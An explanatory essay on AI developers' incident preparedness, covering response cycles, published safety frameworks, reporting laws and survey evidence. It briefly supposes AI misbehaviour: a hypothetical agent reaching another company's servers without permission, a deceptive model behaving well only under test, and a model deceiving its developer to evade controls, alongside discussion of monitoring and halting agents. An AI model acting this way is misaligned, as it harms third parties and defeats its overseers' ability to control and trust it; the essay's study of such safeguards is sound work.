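# How AI companies prepare for rare, severe failures, and why the work is put off

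## What it means to prepare for a rare failure

A rare severe failure, such as a dam collapse or a reactor accident, is unlikely in any one year but would cause very great harm if it happened. The companies that train the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also face such risks. A thief may copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and the developer could then no longer control who uses it. A user may find a harmful application that nobody at the company foresaw. An agent, a model that carries out multi-step tasks by running commands and calling other software, may access systems without permission.

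Low yearly odds are easy to misread. A failure with a 2 per cent chance each year (an invented figure) has about an 18 per cent chance of happening at least once in ten years, since 1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18. A manager who stays for three years has about a 6 per cent chance of seeing it happen.

Prevention is work that makes a failure less likely. Preparedness is work done beforehand to help staff notice a failure sooner, handle it better and limit the harm. If *p* is the yearly probability of a failure and *H* the harm it does, the expected yearly harm is *p* × *H*; prevention lowers *p* and preparedness lowers *H*. For theft of a model's weights, encrypting the file and letting only a handful of staff near it are prevention. An alarm on unusually large outbound transfers, a tested way to revoke every password within minutes and an agreed contact in government are preparedness. If a thief gets in,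 these measures may let the company cut the transfer off partway instead of learning of it months later. Companies don't all use the terms this way. Much of what OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and other safety frameworks (developers' published policies on severe risks) cover is prevention in the sense used here.

Safety engineers generally put prevention first, because designing out a hazard is better than reacting to an accident. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a report for the think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, accepts that priority but argues that prevention will not be enough for AI. Tests before release are immature, and a general-purpose model has too many uses to test them all. Some dangers appear only outside the laboratory, where the model interacts with other software and hostile users. A deceptive model might recognise a test and behave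 well until it is over. A model can also become more capable after release without being retrained. In one of the report's invented scenarios, a company responds to customer feedback by raising the number of prompts that users may send per hour. That change alone makes autonomous agents built on the model practical, and some users use them for political destabilisation and industrial espionage.

### The response cycle

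O'Brien and colleagues adapted a 2012 guide to handling computer security incidents, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, to deal with failures that prevention does not stop. Their cycle has four stages: prepare, monitor and analyse, execute, and recover and follow up. Later writing on AI borrows this scheme. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) reprints their diagram, and Neilon's *From Crisis to Control* (2024) explains the cycle for a general reader.

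In the preparation stage, staff work out which failures are plausible and trace each to a particular weakness. They set triggers, which are conditions fixed in advance that start a planned action. They write an incident response plan, which sets out how to detect, grade, contain and report an incident and names the roles involved. They also arrange fallbacks for customers who would be in trouble if the model became unavailable.

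Monitoring and analysis is the daily work of collecting logs, continuing to test the model after release and following outside reports. In the scenario about prompt limits, the first sign of misuse comes from journalists. Staff pass anything that looks serious to someone with the power to act. Alarms are hard to tune because making them sensitive enough to catch a real event can also give analysts more false reports than they can handle.

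During execution, the company first judges how bad the incident is, then picks a restriction, applies it, and tells customers and the authorities. O'Brien and colleagues sort the possible restrictions into five groups: blocking particular users, capping how often anyone may use the model, removing a capability or feature, forbidding certain applications, and shutting the model down. They want the whole range available because a shutdown can break products that other firms have built on the model and, in some industries, endanger lives. A company that can only shut the model down will therefore hesitate to act. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, but neither had been out long enough for much to depend on it. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will be slower to withdraw a model that thousands of businesses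 rely on.

In recovery and follow-up, engineers repair the fault, test the repair and restore service. They then look for the root cause and use what they learn to update the threat models and triggers, which makes the scheme a cycle.

Someone at the company has to be responsible for these preparations. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a security operations centre, a team that typically keeps watch around the clock, though they think the choice of team matters less than whether the company can name it. Neilon likewise argues that the restrictions work best only when a plan sets out when to use them and who decides. Neither work tests that claim. The two scenarios in *Deployment corrections* are invented, and in both the hard part is done before the trouble starts. A team is already on watch and knows whom to contact, and in one scenario a playbook exists for that very situation.

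### A Saturday night

Suppose an AI company has left an agent running on a long programming task inside its own network. At 11.40 on a Saturday night, the engineer on call gets an alert that the agent may be sending commands to another company's servers.

O'Brien and colleagues wrote for models that customers reach through the developer's own interface, so applying their cycle to an internal agent is an extension. In one way the internal case is easier, because there are no customers to cut off. In another it is harder, because any damage is on machines that the developer can neither inspect nor switch off. The alert may also be false; perhaps the address belongs to a harmless test server. Within the hour, somebody must answer four questions:

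1. Who may stop the run?
2. Who gets a phone call, and who then takes charge?
3. What evidence must the team keep?
4. Who tells the other company, and how soon?

To decide whether to stop the run, the engineer can compare the expected harm of continuing with the expected cost of stopping. Let *q* be the probability that the alert is right, *C* the cost of a needless stop, and *L* the further harm that another hour would do if the alert is right. Stopping is worth it when *q* × *L* is greater than *C*, that is, when *q* is greater than *C*/*L*. Suppose, for illustration, that a needless stop wastes $50,000 of computing time and another hour of intrusion does $2 million of damage. The threshold is then 2.5 per cent, so the engineer should stop the run even if 95 per cent of such alerts are false.

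The engineer is badly placed to decide at midnight that the run should stop. They know that stopping could set back a week of colleagues' work and Thursday's launch, but they can only guess at the harm to strangers, and it is unclear whether someone of their rank may stop the run. The natural response is to ring a manager and wait. The company could have weighed the consequences in advance and written a rule that whoever is on call may stop any run that appears to touch outside systems, without asking permission or facing a penalty for a false alarm. It could also have made the trigger automatic. O'Brien and colleagues favour automatic triggers where a failure moves fast, and manual ones where the decision needs deliberation or monitoring has missed something. An agent can issue many commands while the engineer waits for a manager to answer, which argues for pausing the run automatically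 here and having a person decide afterwards whether to resume it.

An incident commander is the one person with authority to direct the response while an incident lasts. If the company hasn't named that person on a rota, three managers may each assume that another has taken charge, or two of them may give opposite orders. The company also needs a deputy with the same powers in case the commander can't be reached, for example because she is on a flight. Having a deputy is a simple case of decision redundancy, which means having more than one person or body able to make, check or stop a critical decision. Choosing which specialists to wake is less important, and the commander can do that during the incident.

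Killing the agent's process stops it quickly but may wipe the machine's working memory, and with it part of the record of what the agent did. The outside company will want that record to find out what changed on its servers. A team that has planned for this freezes the machine and copies its state instead, which takes little longer. But if nobody turned on logging of outbound commands before the run began, nothing the team does on Saturday can recover a record of those commands.

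If an agent reaches another company's servers, telling that company is the decision the developer is most likely to put off. The developer's lawyers will want to be certain first. Meanwhile, the other company's staff may be fighting what they think is a criminal attack, and they lose time until they are told. A plan can specify who makes the call, how sure that person has to be, what the first message contains, and whether the law also requires a report to a public authority. It can't list the right phone number, because nobody knows in advance whose servers an agent will reach.

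Some questions have to wait for the incident, such as whether the alert is right, how far the agent got, and whether other agents with the same set-up are doing the same thing. The answers depend on facts that don't exist until then. But a company can decide in advance who has authority, what cost is acceptable and what records to keep, because those answers hardly depend on the facts of the incident. Leaving these questions open gains the company nothing, and it means that whoever happens to be awake has to answer them.

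Planning for an incident is useful even if the real one doesn't look like the plan. Dwight Eisenhower, the US president and former commander of the Allied forces in Europe, told a conference in November 1957 that "Plans are worthless, but planning is everything", a saying he had heard in the Army (*Dwight D. Eisenhower Quotes*). The addresses and timings in a plan may all turn out wrong, but once a company has worked out who may stop a run, that decision still applies when the agent and the victim are different.

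### Important but not urgent

Answering the Saturday questions in writing might take a few people a week or two. The work is important but has no deadline, so they put it off to do work that has one.

This distinction, too, goes back to Eisenhower, who was quoting someone else. On 19 August 1954, in Evanston, Illinois, he told the Second Assembly of the World Council of Churches about an unnamed former college president who had "two kinds of problems, the urgent and the important", and who found that "the urgent are not important, and the important are never urgent". *Eisenhower's "Urgent/Important" Principle* (2019), a time-management handout, names the source as J. Roscoe Miller, president of Northwestern University, which fits badly with the word "former". The website Serve to Lead attributes the idea to Eisenhower himself and says the important is only "seldom" urgent.

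The softer wording is more accurate for rare failures. An incident response plan is not urgent on an ordinary day, but it becomes urgent at 11.40 on the Saturday, when it is too late to write one. Eisenhower described a similar problem in government. In the speech, as transcribed on the history website Past Daily, he complained that officials have "no opportunity to deal with the matter until it becomes a crisis", and he envied the delegates their chance to plan for the years ahead. According to the business newsletter *IP36*, he hoped that their meeting might give important matters "the touch of urgency".

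The four-box matrix became popular later, through Stephen Covey's 1989 bestseller *The 7 Habits of Highly Effective People*. It sorts tasks by whether they are important and whether they are urgent. In the usual version, a person immediately does the tasks that are both urgent and important, schedules the important ones that are not urgent, delegates the urgent ones that are not important, and drops the rest. Serve to Lead credits Eisenhower with inventing the matrix, but the passage he quoted describes two kinds of problem without sorting them into four boxes.

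Batista (2016), in *Importance vs. Urgency*, explains why important work tends to slip even when it has a date. Other people want everything on their own agendas treated as urgent, while often nobody else cares about your important work that can wait. The pressure in a company is worse than the matrix implies, because the task that displaces the response plan is often important too. It may be a product launch, or a safety test that has to finish before the launch. If there is always more urgent and important work, a rule to finish it first will postpone the plan forever. This is all management advice, however, and it doesn't establish whether AI developers behave this way.

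### Why direct evidence is scarce

The best evidence on that question, and on whether preparation helps, would be a long record of severe failures at companies that had prepared and companies that had not, but no such record exists for AI. In early 2024, the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* noted that researchers lacked a good empirical understanding of how likely the most serious risks were, and that no empirical study had shown whether developers' safeguards prevent them.

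Part of that gap exists because the field is young, and much of the rest because severe failures are rare. Suppose five companies each face a 2 per cent chance of disaster per year. The chance that none of them has one in three years is about 74 per cent. If better prevention halves the yearly risk, that chance rises only to 86 per cent. An observer who sees no disasters in those three years has therefore learned very little about which risk the companies face. Preparedness is even harder to judge because its main benefit appears only after something goes wrong, and someone must then estimate how the event would have gone without the plan.

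Researchers therefore depend mostly on indirect evidence. Company policies set out what developers have promised to do, laws set out what they must do, and outside assessors and staff can report whether they do it. Researchers can use formal models to explain why a well-meaning organisation would put the work off, and controlled experiments to isolate one part of the problem, such as whether a second approver catches the first one's mistakes. They can also study records of tabletop exercises, where the people who would respond talk through an invented incident, and live drills, where those people carry out the response on real or copied systems. The incidents from 2026 are the closest thing to a direct test. They include near misses, which could have caused serious harm but did not.

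## What company policies and laws require

Documents are the easiest evidence to get. Developers publish their safety frameworks, many old versions remain online, and laws in California and Europe now require the largest companies to publish part of their plans. A reader can learn from these documents whether a company publicly promised that staff would answer the phone on a Saturday night, and whether it later withdrew the promise, but not whether staff would actually answer.

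### OpenAI's safety drills

The clearest early promise to run safety drills is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023. It set up a Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff from across the company who advise its leaders on severe risks, and made the group responsible for calling drills, with at least one a year recommended. Drills would let staff work out the right default response to some foreseeable emergencies and practise it until it became "muscle memory". OpenAI also wanted to see how that response held up under the pressures of its own business and culture. A drill could reveal an engineer's worry about an upcoming launch before that worry affects the response to a real emergency.

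OpenAI (2023) put its Preparedness team, which also did the testing and forecasting, in charge of the drills. The advisory group could recommend a drill, but OpenAI's leadership made the final decision, which the board could overrule. The people responsible for the launch schedule could therefore decline to interrupt it for a drill.

The same framework included an emergency procedure called the fast track. If a severe risk developed quickly, the Preparedness team could ask the advisory group to process its report urgently, while the group's chair coordinated an immediate response with the company's leaders. In OpenAI's hypothetical example, its researchers discover a much more effective way of prompting a model and now forecast that the company's next model will reach the "critical" level for cyberattacks within six months. They call for a fast track, the advisory group and the chief executive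 agree, and the company stops work on that model until mitigations are in place.

Six months' warning leaves plenty of time to respond. OpenAI's fast track sped up decisions about forecasts. It had no time limit, no deputy for the chair and no provision for nights or weekends. It would have been little help with an agent already sending commands to another company's servers.

OpenAI replaced this framework in April 2025. The change log of the new version, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), includes an entry that begins "Deprioritize safety drills". OpenAI said it was shifting its attention to assessing how well its safeguards work and to continuous red-teaming, in which testers attack a safeguard to see whether it holds. It considered this approach "more durable".

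Red-teaming, the replacement, is meant to prevent failures by finding holes in a safeguard before an attacker or a model does. A drill assumes the safeguard has already failed and tests whether the right person hears about it and has the authority to act, which even weekly red-teaming might not reveal.

OpenAI's examples of evidence that a safeguard works include measures of response: how fast its monitoring staff detect and stop misuse, how long engineers take to close a newly discovered way around the safeguards, and studies of whether people act on a monitor's warning before significant harm occurs. But OpenAI doesn't commit to using any of them, and each covers only one team or one tool, while a drill can follow an incident from the first alarm to the chief executive.

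The 2025 framework keeps the fast track in an appendix, but the wording for who can request it has changed from "the Preparedness team" to "we". This may make no difference inside the company, but a worried employee can't tell from the new version who is entitled to ask. The 2025 framework also drops the monthly report that the Preparedness team had to send to the advisory group, the leadership and the board under the 2023 version. It ties the main reports to particular deployments instead, so they no longer serve as a regular reminder.

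The 2025 framework does contain one firm requirement to halt development. OpenAI tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. If a model reaches the "Critical" level in any of them, the company must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. In April 2025 it had not specified them and had set no date for doing so, though it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026 and had already concluded that an unreleased system called Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the overhead of the company's new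 monitoring at about 20 per cent of compute.

### OpenAI's incident response plan

OpenAI's most detailed public account of how it would handle an incident is in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), which it wrote to satisfy Californian and European rules. OpenAI keeps an internal AI Safety Incident Response Plan and publishes a summary of less than two pages. A separate plan covers some cybersecurity incidents.

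The governance framework applies to smaller disasters than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does. It includes the risk that a model materially contributes to a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The Preparedness Framework's threshold is death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The response plan is broader still, since it also covers incidents that no law requires the company to report.

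The response begins with detection and triage. OpenAI expects to learn of problems through automated monitoring, employees, support tickets, regulators, the press, or its own review of activity on and off its platform. Staff then follow the plan to decide whether the event counts as an AI safety incident, grade its severity and notify the appropriate internal teams.

Response teams next investigate the root cause, scope and impact, and contain the incident if necessary. After the investigation, the company works on longer-term fixes. It may also hold a retrospective, "if needed", to record the lessons and deal with unfinished actions. It is odd that this step is optional, because the cycle O'Brien and colleagues describe depends on it.

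The last stage is external reporting. Staff determine whether any law requires a report and whether they should contact outsiders in some other way. If a report is required, they write it from the investigation's findings and send it to the authorities by the legal deadline.

The outline is sensible, but it answers few of the questions that the engineer faced on Saturday night. OpenAI refers to response teams that contain incidents, but doesn't state who may order a run to stop or whether the person on call can do so alone. It names no incident commander or deputy and doesn't mention preserving evidence. Calling the company whose servers the agent has entered would presumably count as "advisable" outreach, but OpenAI doesn't make anyone in particular responsible for the call. The public text also doesn't include a severity scale, target times for acting on an alarm, or drills. Elsewhere in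 the document, OpenAI says it can respond to security incidents around the clock ("27/7/365" [sic]).

The full plan may cover all of this. A company has good reason to keep names and phone numbers out of a public document, since an attacker could use them. It has less reason to withhold the severity scale or the target times. Knowing that the company aims to contain a top-grade incident within an hour would help a thief very little, and it would let outsiders check afterwards whether the company met that target.

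Coverage of internal use is another weakness. OpenAI applies the framework's risk process to models it has released, and "in some cases" to models that only its own staff use, where the risk comes from a model evading oversight. The process might or might not cover an agent working on a long programming task inside the company's network. Someone has to decide whether it does, preferably before an alarm is raised.

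### Anthropic's readiness promise

The governance section of Anthropic's main safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, committed the company to develop internal procedures for incident scenarios. Its examples were pausing training because a model had reached a dangerous level of capability, responding to a security incident that involved model weights, and responding to severe jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) or other vulnerabilities in a released model, if necessary by restricting access. The policy added, "We will run exercises to ensure our readiness for incident scenarios," but did not specify how many exercises or a date for the first.

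Version 2.2 also set out escalating steps for when a model turned out to need stronger protection than Anthropic could immediately provide. The company would start with interim measures, such as blocking certain responses, switching to a less capable model in one subject area or making automated monitoring more sensitive. If those were inadequate, it would replace the model with a weaker one, or delete the weights if the problem was security. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable as the one it couldn't protect, and it promised to warn internal stakeholders beforehand that such pauses might happen. Giving this warning takes little effort, and a research team that knows its training run might be paused will argue less if that happens.

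The readiness item is missing from the current policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026 and lists eight governance commitments. They cover a responsible officer, briefings for the Long-Term Benefit Trust (an outside body with a say over the policy), sharing risk reports with staff, reports of noncompliance, limits on non-disparagement agreements, internal review, a roughly annual outside review, and the procedure for changing the policy. None covers incident procedures or exercises. In the change log, Anthropic describes version 3.0, of February 2026, as a comprehensive rewrite and refers readers elsewhere for the reasoning. The readiness promise does not appear in that entry or the four after it.

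Anthropic has not necessarily dropped the work. It says it wants to limit the policy to its most central measures and will address legal requirements in separate documents. California's law requires developers to publish how they respond to critical safety incidents, and the compliance framework Anthropic released for that law in December 2025 covers its response to safety incidents. Anthropic may also continue the exercises without publicly promising to do so.

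Of the three scenarios, the one about pausing training is now less relevant. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy tied a pause in training to a capability threshold, so staff needed a procedure for pausing. Version 3.4 commits Anthropic to delay in two situations that depend on competitors: when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, and when all its rivals at that level can make a strong case that they have contained the risk. Anthropic can still choose to pause at other times. The scenarios about stolen weights and severe jailbreaks are as relevant as before.

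Moving the promise out of the policy has a practical effect even if Anthropic continues the exercises. The yearly outside review covers whether Anthropic kept the policy's main procedural commitments, and staff can report breaches of the policy through a protected channel. Neither check covers exercises that the policy no longer mentions. For example, an employee who noticed that nobody had rehearsed a theft of weights for two years could have reported a breach of version 2.2, but would have no rule to cite under version 3.4.

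### The roadmap as a forcing function

Version 3 of the policy added another way to get neglected work done. Anthropic must maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals in security, alignment, safeguards and policy that are meant to be ambitious but achievable. All full-time employees, the board and the Trust receive the roadmap, and the public gets a redacted version. Anthropic reports whether it has met each goal and sets new ones. It may change the goals, but it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it failed to meet it.

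Anthropic hopes that this will act as a "forcing function", something that makes people do work they would otherwise put off. It explains that safety improvements need several parts of the company to cooperate and sometimes make sacrifices, and that they can conflict with immediate commercial priorities. This is close to the earlier account of important but not urgent work. Because a developer is acknowledging in its own policy that such work is hard to prioritise, this is good evidence that the problem exists. It is weaker evidence that the remedy works, which is supported mainly by Anthropic's own view that earlier versions of the policy had the same effect.

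Missing a public goal is embarrassing. A company that has to mark one as missed loses some credibility with employees and customers, which doesn't happen when it postpones a private intention. However, Anthropic sets its own goals and judges whether it has met them, and it explicitly distinguishes these public goals from hard commitments. The pressure to meet them therefore depends on outsiders reading the results and caring.

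Anthropic (2026) reported in April that it had met two goals by launching a set of "moonshot" security research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to its data retention rules could improve its safeguards. These are modest early steps, though easy to verify. Anthropic replaced the first goal with more detailed goals for carrying out the projects.

A roadmap commits a company only to the work it lists. The most useful plan for incidents in the policy's summary is what Anthropic calls "eyes on everything". The company would keep logs of all critical AI development in one place and use AI to search them for security threats and for worrying behaviour by people or models. If the company in the Saturday example had done this, its team would have a record of what the agent sent. The summary also lists stronger internal red-teaming and regular tests of how Anthropic's models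 behave, but no rehearsals of the response to an incident.

Fixed deadlines can make safety work less thorough. Anthropic's original policy required a new round of evaluations every three months. In October 2024, the company disclosed that the latest round had been three days late and that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It then lengthened the interval to six months, explaining in the change log that the shorter one had forced teams to favour frequent evaluations over more comprehensive ones and better methods. The deadline got the work done nearly on time, but at lower quality. A yearly exercise could have the same problem if staff repeat an easy scenario just to meet the requirement.

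A stronger rule would hold up the urgent work until the important work is finished. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, is a step towards one. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practice and the investigation of incidents in which a model misbehaves. If OpenAI made this a binding rule, the team that wanted the run to continue would have its own reason to want the safety work finished. For now, OpenAI regards full safety cases, which are comprehensive arguments from evidence that a risk is acceptable, as an aspiration, and the framework for putting them into practice is unfinished.

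### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

In Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025 version), a "response plan" is a plan of extra safeguards that the company draws up for a model when tests show it is nearing a dangerous level of capability. This is more like OpenAI's fast track than an incident response plan. Google DeepMind also aims to share information with governments if a model reaches such a level and poses a serious, unmitigated risk to public safety.

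Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 likewise deals mostly with decisions before release. Meta would stop developing a model if it judged the risk critical. If it judged the risk high, it would not release the model until it had reduced that risk.

xAI was more concrete about emergencies. In its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 it listed what it might do on learning of an imminent and seriously harmful event, including a loss of control over a model. It would alert law enforcement, cut off the accounts involved, and if necessary shut the whole system down for a time while it worked out a more targeted response. These are real containment steps, and the full shutdown comes with a condition for using it. The list did not settle which member of staff could order one.

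### Legal duties and deadlines

Until recently, a company could change any of these promises at any time. Laws now make a few of them binding. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that covers, among other things, how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act is similar but has a shorter reporting deadline.

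In the European Union, the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets the reporting deadlines in days. Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta declined.

China's government added AI security to the hazards in its national emergency plan in February 2025, but the plan mainly directs public authorities. The firm deadlines for companies come from separate rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents. Those rules apply to network operators in general and cover an AI failure only if it is also a cybersecurity incident.

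| Instrument | Status | Duty to prepare | What the company reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a framework that covers incident response | Critical safety incidents, to the state Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Publish and follow a safety framework | Safety incidents, to the state | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred |
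| EU Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | Voluntary way to comply with the AI Act | Keep a safety and security framework and methods for tracking serious incidents | Serious incidents, to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |
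| China, national emergency plan and cybersecurity reporting rules | Plan revised in February 2025; reporting rules in force since November 2025 | Emergency plans for cybersecurity incidents | Cybersecurity incidents above the lowest of four grades, to the authorities | 1 hour for operators of critical information infrastructure; 4 hours for most other operators |

Reporting deadlines range from one hour to 15 days, but the definition of a reportable incident matters as much. Suppose a thief copies a model's weights and nobody has yet been harmed. Under the Code, the theft is a serious cybersecurity breach, and the developer has five days to report it. SB 53 counts unauthorised access to weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so on a plain reading the developer need not report the theft in California until somebody is hurt.

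SB 53 probably wouldn't require a report about the Saturday agent either. The law covers loss of control over a model when that causes death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that gets onto another company's servers without deceiving anyone, and does only financial damage, meets neither description unless the damage is enormous. Any report would go to the state. SB 53 doesn't require the developer to call the company whose machines the agent is on, although that call would help most that night.

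The starting point of each reporting deadline also matters. New York's 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, so a less prepared company may have more time to report. A company with a clear severity scale can make that judgement in an hour, while one without may debate it for a week before the 72 hours begin.

Reporting duties indirectly create some preparedness. A legal team that may have to file within 72 hours has a reason to draft the form and agree who signs it in advance, and engineers have a reason to keep the logs needed to complete it. But these duties become urgent only once an incident happens. SB 53 requires a developer to describe its response but not to rehearse it. China's Cybersecurity Law goes further by requiring operators of critical information infrastructure to hold regular drills of their emergency plans, though an AI developer is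 covered only if the authorities classify it as such an operator.

### Plans written to reassure

The sociologist Lee Clarke's research gives reason for caution about these requirements. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), he studied American plans for cleaning up huge oil spills, evacuating Long Island after a nuclear accident and recovering from nuclear war. He called such plans "fantasy documents" because the planners had little or no experience of events on that scale, and often no realistic means of coping with them. The plans were still useful for persuading regulators and the public that experts had the danger under control. Clarke did not think the planners were generally lying, and many of them believed what they had written.

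Before the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, the companies that ran the port had an approved plan for a very large spill. The plan had existed for years, and it called for equipment to reach the scene within about five hours. On the night of the spill, the response barge was out of service, and it took more than twice that long to arrive.

Clarke also described how planners come to trust such documents by treating a hazard nobody has handled as a version of one that people handle all the time. Oil companies had cleaned up many small spills, so they expected a giant one to be similar. The same objection can be made against AI developers because so much of their planning comes from computer security, as does the cycle that O'Brien and colleagues describe. Computer security methods suit the theft of model weights, which is a computer break-in. It is less clear that they suit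 an AI agent acting as an intruder inside the company's own network, because staff started the agent deliberately, it has legitimate access, and it may have been reading the same logs as the people looking for it.

Publishing a plan gives outsiders some ability to audit it. Anyone can compare OpenAI's 2023 and 2025 frameworks and see that the company dropped the drills, a change it recorded itself. If the plan had been secret, OpenAI could have dropped them without outsiders noticing. SB 53 adds a penalty for developers that don't follow their own frameworks.

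Auditing has limits, though. Anthropic's outside review covers procedural compliance and explicitly excludes substantive outcomes, so a reviewer could confirm that a procedure exists without asking whether it would work. The prospect of an audit also gives lawyers a reason to write vaguely, because no reviewer can fault a company for missing a retrospective it promised only "if needed". OpenAI's promise of a yearly drill, which was the easiest to check of the promises on exercises described here, lasted 16 months.

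OpenAI's frameworks show that it thought in 2023 that it should practise for emergencies, and that it gave this a lower priority in 2025. They don't show whether it held any drills in between. To find out, an auditor would need a drill's scenario, the names of the people who took part, and a list of what went wrong.

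## What outside assessors and staff report

The most direct attempt to find out which AI developers rehearse for emergencies is one multiple-choice question in a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report in which outside experts grade nine AI companies on safety. Five of the nine returned the survey, and only Z.ai, a Chinese developer with no published safety framework, reported holding a full live drill in the previous year.

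The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. For the July 2026 edition, its staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June, so the grades predate that summer's incidents. Seven reviewers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then gave letter grades in six domains. Not every reviewer graded every domain, and each decided how to weigh the indicators. On a scale where an A is 4.0, the averages ranged from 2.66 for Anthropic and 2.28 for OpenAI down to 0.33 for the French company Mistral. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the reviewers relied largely on public policies, research, press reports and company disclosures, and used the survey as a supplement.

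### Who says they hold drills

The Future of Life Institute asked each company which of five elements of an emergency response capability it had implemented:

1. A way to roll a model back to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours, tested in the past year on internal as well as public deployments.
2. A way to tighten safeguards or switch off particular capabilities worldwide, tested in the same way.
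3. At least one full live drill or simulation in the past 12 months.
4. A written plan for AI safety incidents, with a threshold that starts the response, a named incident commander and a 24-hour duty roster.
5. A round-the-clock line to the relevant government agencies for each type of risk, such as biological or cyber.

A company with all five would have answered several of the questions that the engineer faced on Saturday night.

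| Company | Plan, commander and roster | Live drill in the past year | Rollback and restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Ticked | Ticked | Ticked both, as tested within the year |
| OpenAI | Described formal plans, escalation thresholds, response leads and on-call rotations | Did not mention one | Said it can do both worldwide, and has rolled back a public model |
| Anthropic | Referred to its published documents, one of which provides for an "AI Incident Commander" | Did not mention one | Referred to the same documents |
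| Google DeepMind, Meta | No answer shown | No answer shown | No answer shown |
| xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral | Did not return the survey | Did not return the survey | Did not return the survey |

Z.ai had made similar claims before. A 2025 indicator sheet from the Future of Life Institute lists a live drill at the company in the previous 12 months, a named incident commander and a 24-hour roster. The institute took this from Z.ai's survey response and noted that the company had disclosed no formal or public plan. In both editions, the evidence for the drill comes from Z.ai itself. The institute says it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

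Z.ai may well have held the drill, but outsiders don't know what the scenario was, who took part or what went wrong, so they can't tell whether it was a serious exercise or a brief walk-through. Z.ai also releases the weights of many of its models for anyone to download, and a rollback affects only the copies that the company hosts.

OpenAI's answer is more informative than the public summary of its response plan because it mentions on-call rotations and response leads, but OpenAI did not say whether the person on call may stop a run alone. As evidence that it can roll back a model, OpenAI cited its 2025 withdrawal of an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering. That is better evidence than a ticked box, but by OpenAI's account at the time, the full rollback took about 24 hours, twice the limit in the institute's question. The case also involved a public chatbot, and stopping an internal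 agent involves different staff and controls.

Anthropic answered with links to its Responsible Scaling Policy, its compliance framework and its transparency pages. Under the compliance framework, staff notify the AI Incident Commander, assemble a response team with relevant experts and report to the authorities by the legal deadlines. Anthropic is ahead of most of its competitors on paper because it has this commander role, but the institute's summary includes no deputy or duty roster.

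The question's design may have put careful companies at a disadvantage. The fourth box combines a plan, a threshold, a commander and a roster, so a company with only three of these could not honestly tick it. A lawyer would probably advise writing a paragraph instead, as OpenAI did. A separate box for each item would have shown which ones a company had.

Experts seem to agree that companies should prepare for rare, severe failures. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, a 2023 paper by Schuett and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, reports a survey with 51 respondents from AI companies, universities and civil society. Most agreed with the statement, one of 50, that companies should have an emergency response plan and practise carrying it out. The sample was small and drawn from people who already worked on AI safety or governance. The survey also measured what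 respondents thought companies should do, which is easy to endorse, and not what any company had done.

### Scores for written procedures

The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* scoring sheet (July 2025) rates each company on whether it "has defined escalation procedures in case of incidents". Anthropic and xAI scored 75 per cent, OpenAI 50, Meta 10 and Google DeepMind 0.

These figures are a poor guide to which companies would respond well. xAI had published only a draft framework at the time. A year later, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that xAI lacked any defined decision-making authority and gave it an F for governance. Google DeepMind's zero probably reflects what its safety framework leaves out, since Google has responded to security incidents for many years and its AI laboratory could presumably draw on some of that capacity.

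The most quoted criticisms from the institute's reports concern a different kind of plan, for keeping very capable AI safe. One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) wrote that no company had "anything like a coherent, actionable plan" for keeping human-level AI safe and controllable. The December edition, *AI Safety Index Report* (2025), was similarly critical of plans for preventing catastrophic misuse and loss of control, and found no credible internal monitoring at any of the eight companies it covered. The institute's announcement of that edition, *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* (Cumming, 2025), did acknowledge incremental improvements in areas such as risk assessment. A company could have an excellent duty roster and still deserve these criticisms, because nobody yet knows how to control a system much more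 capable than its developers.

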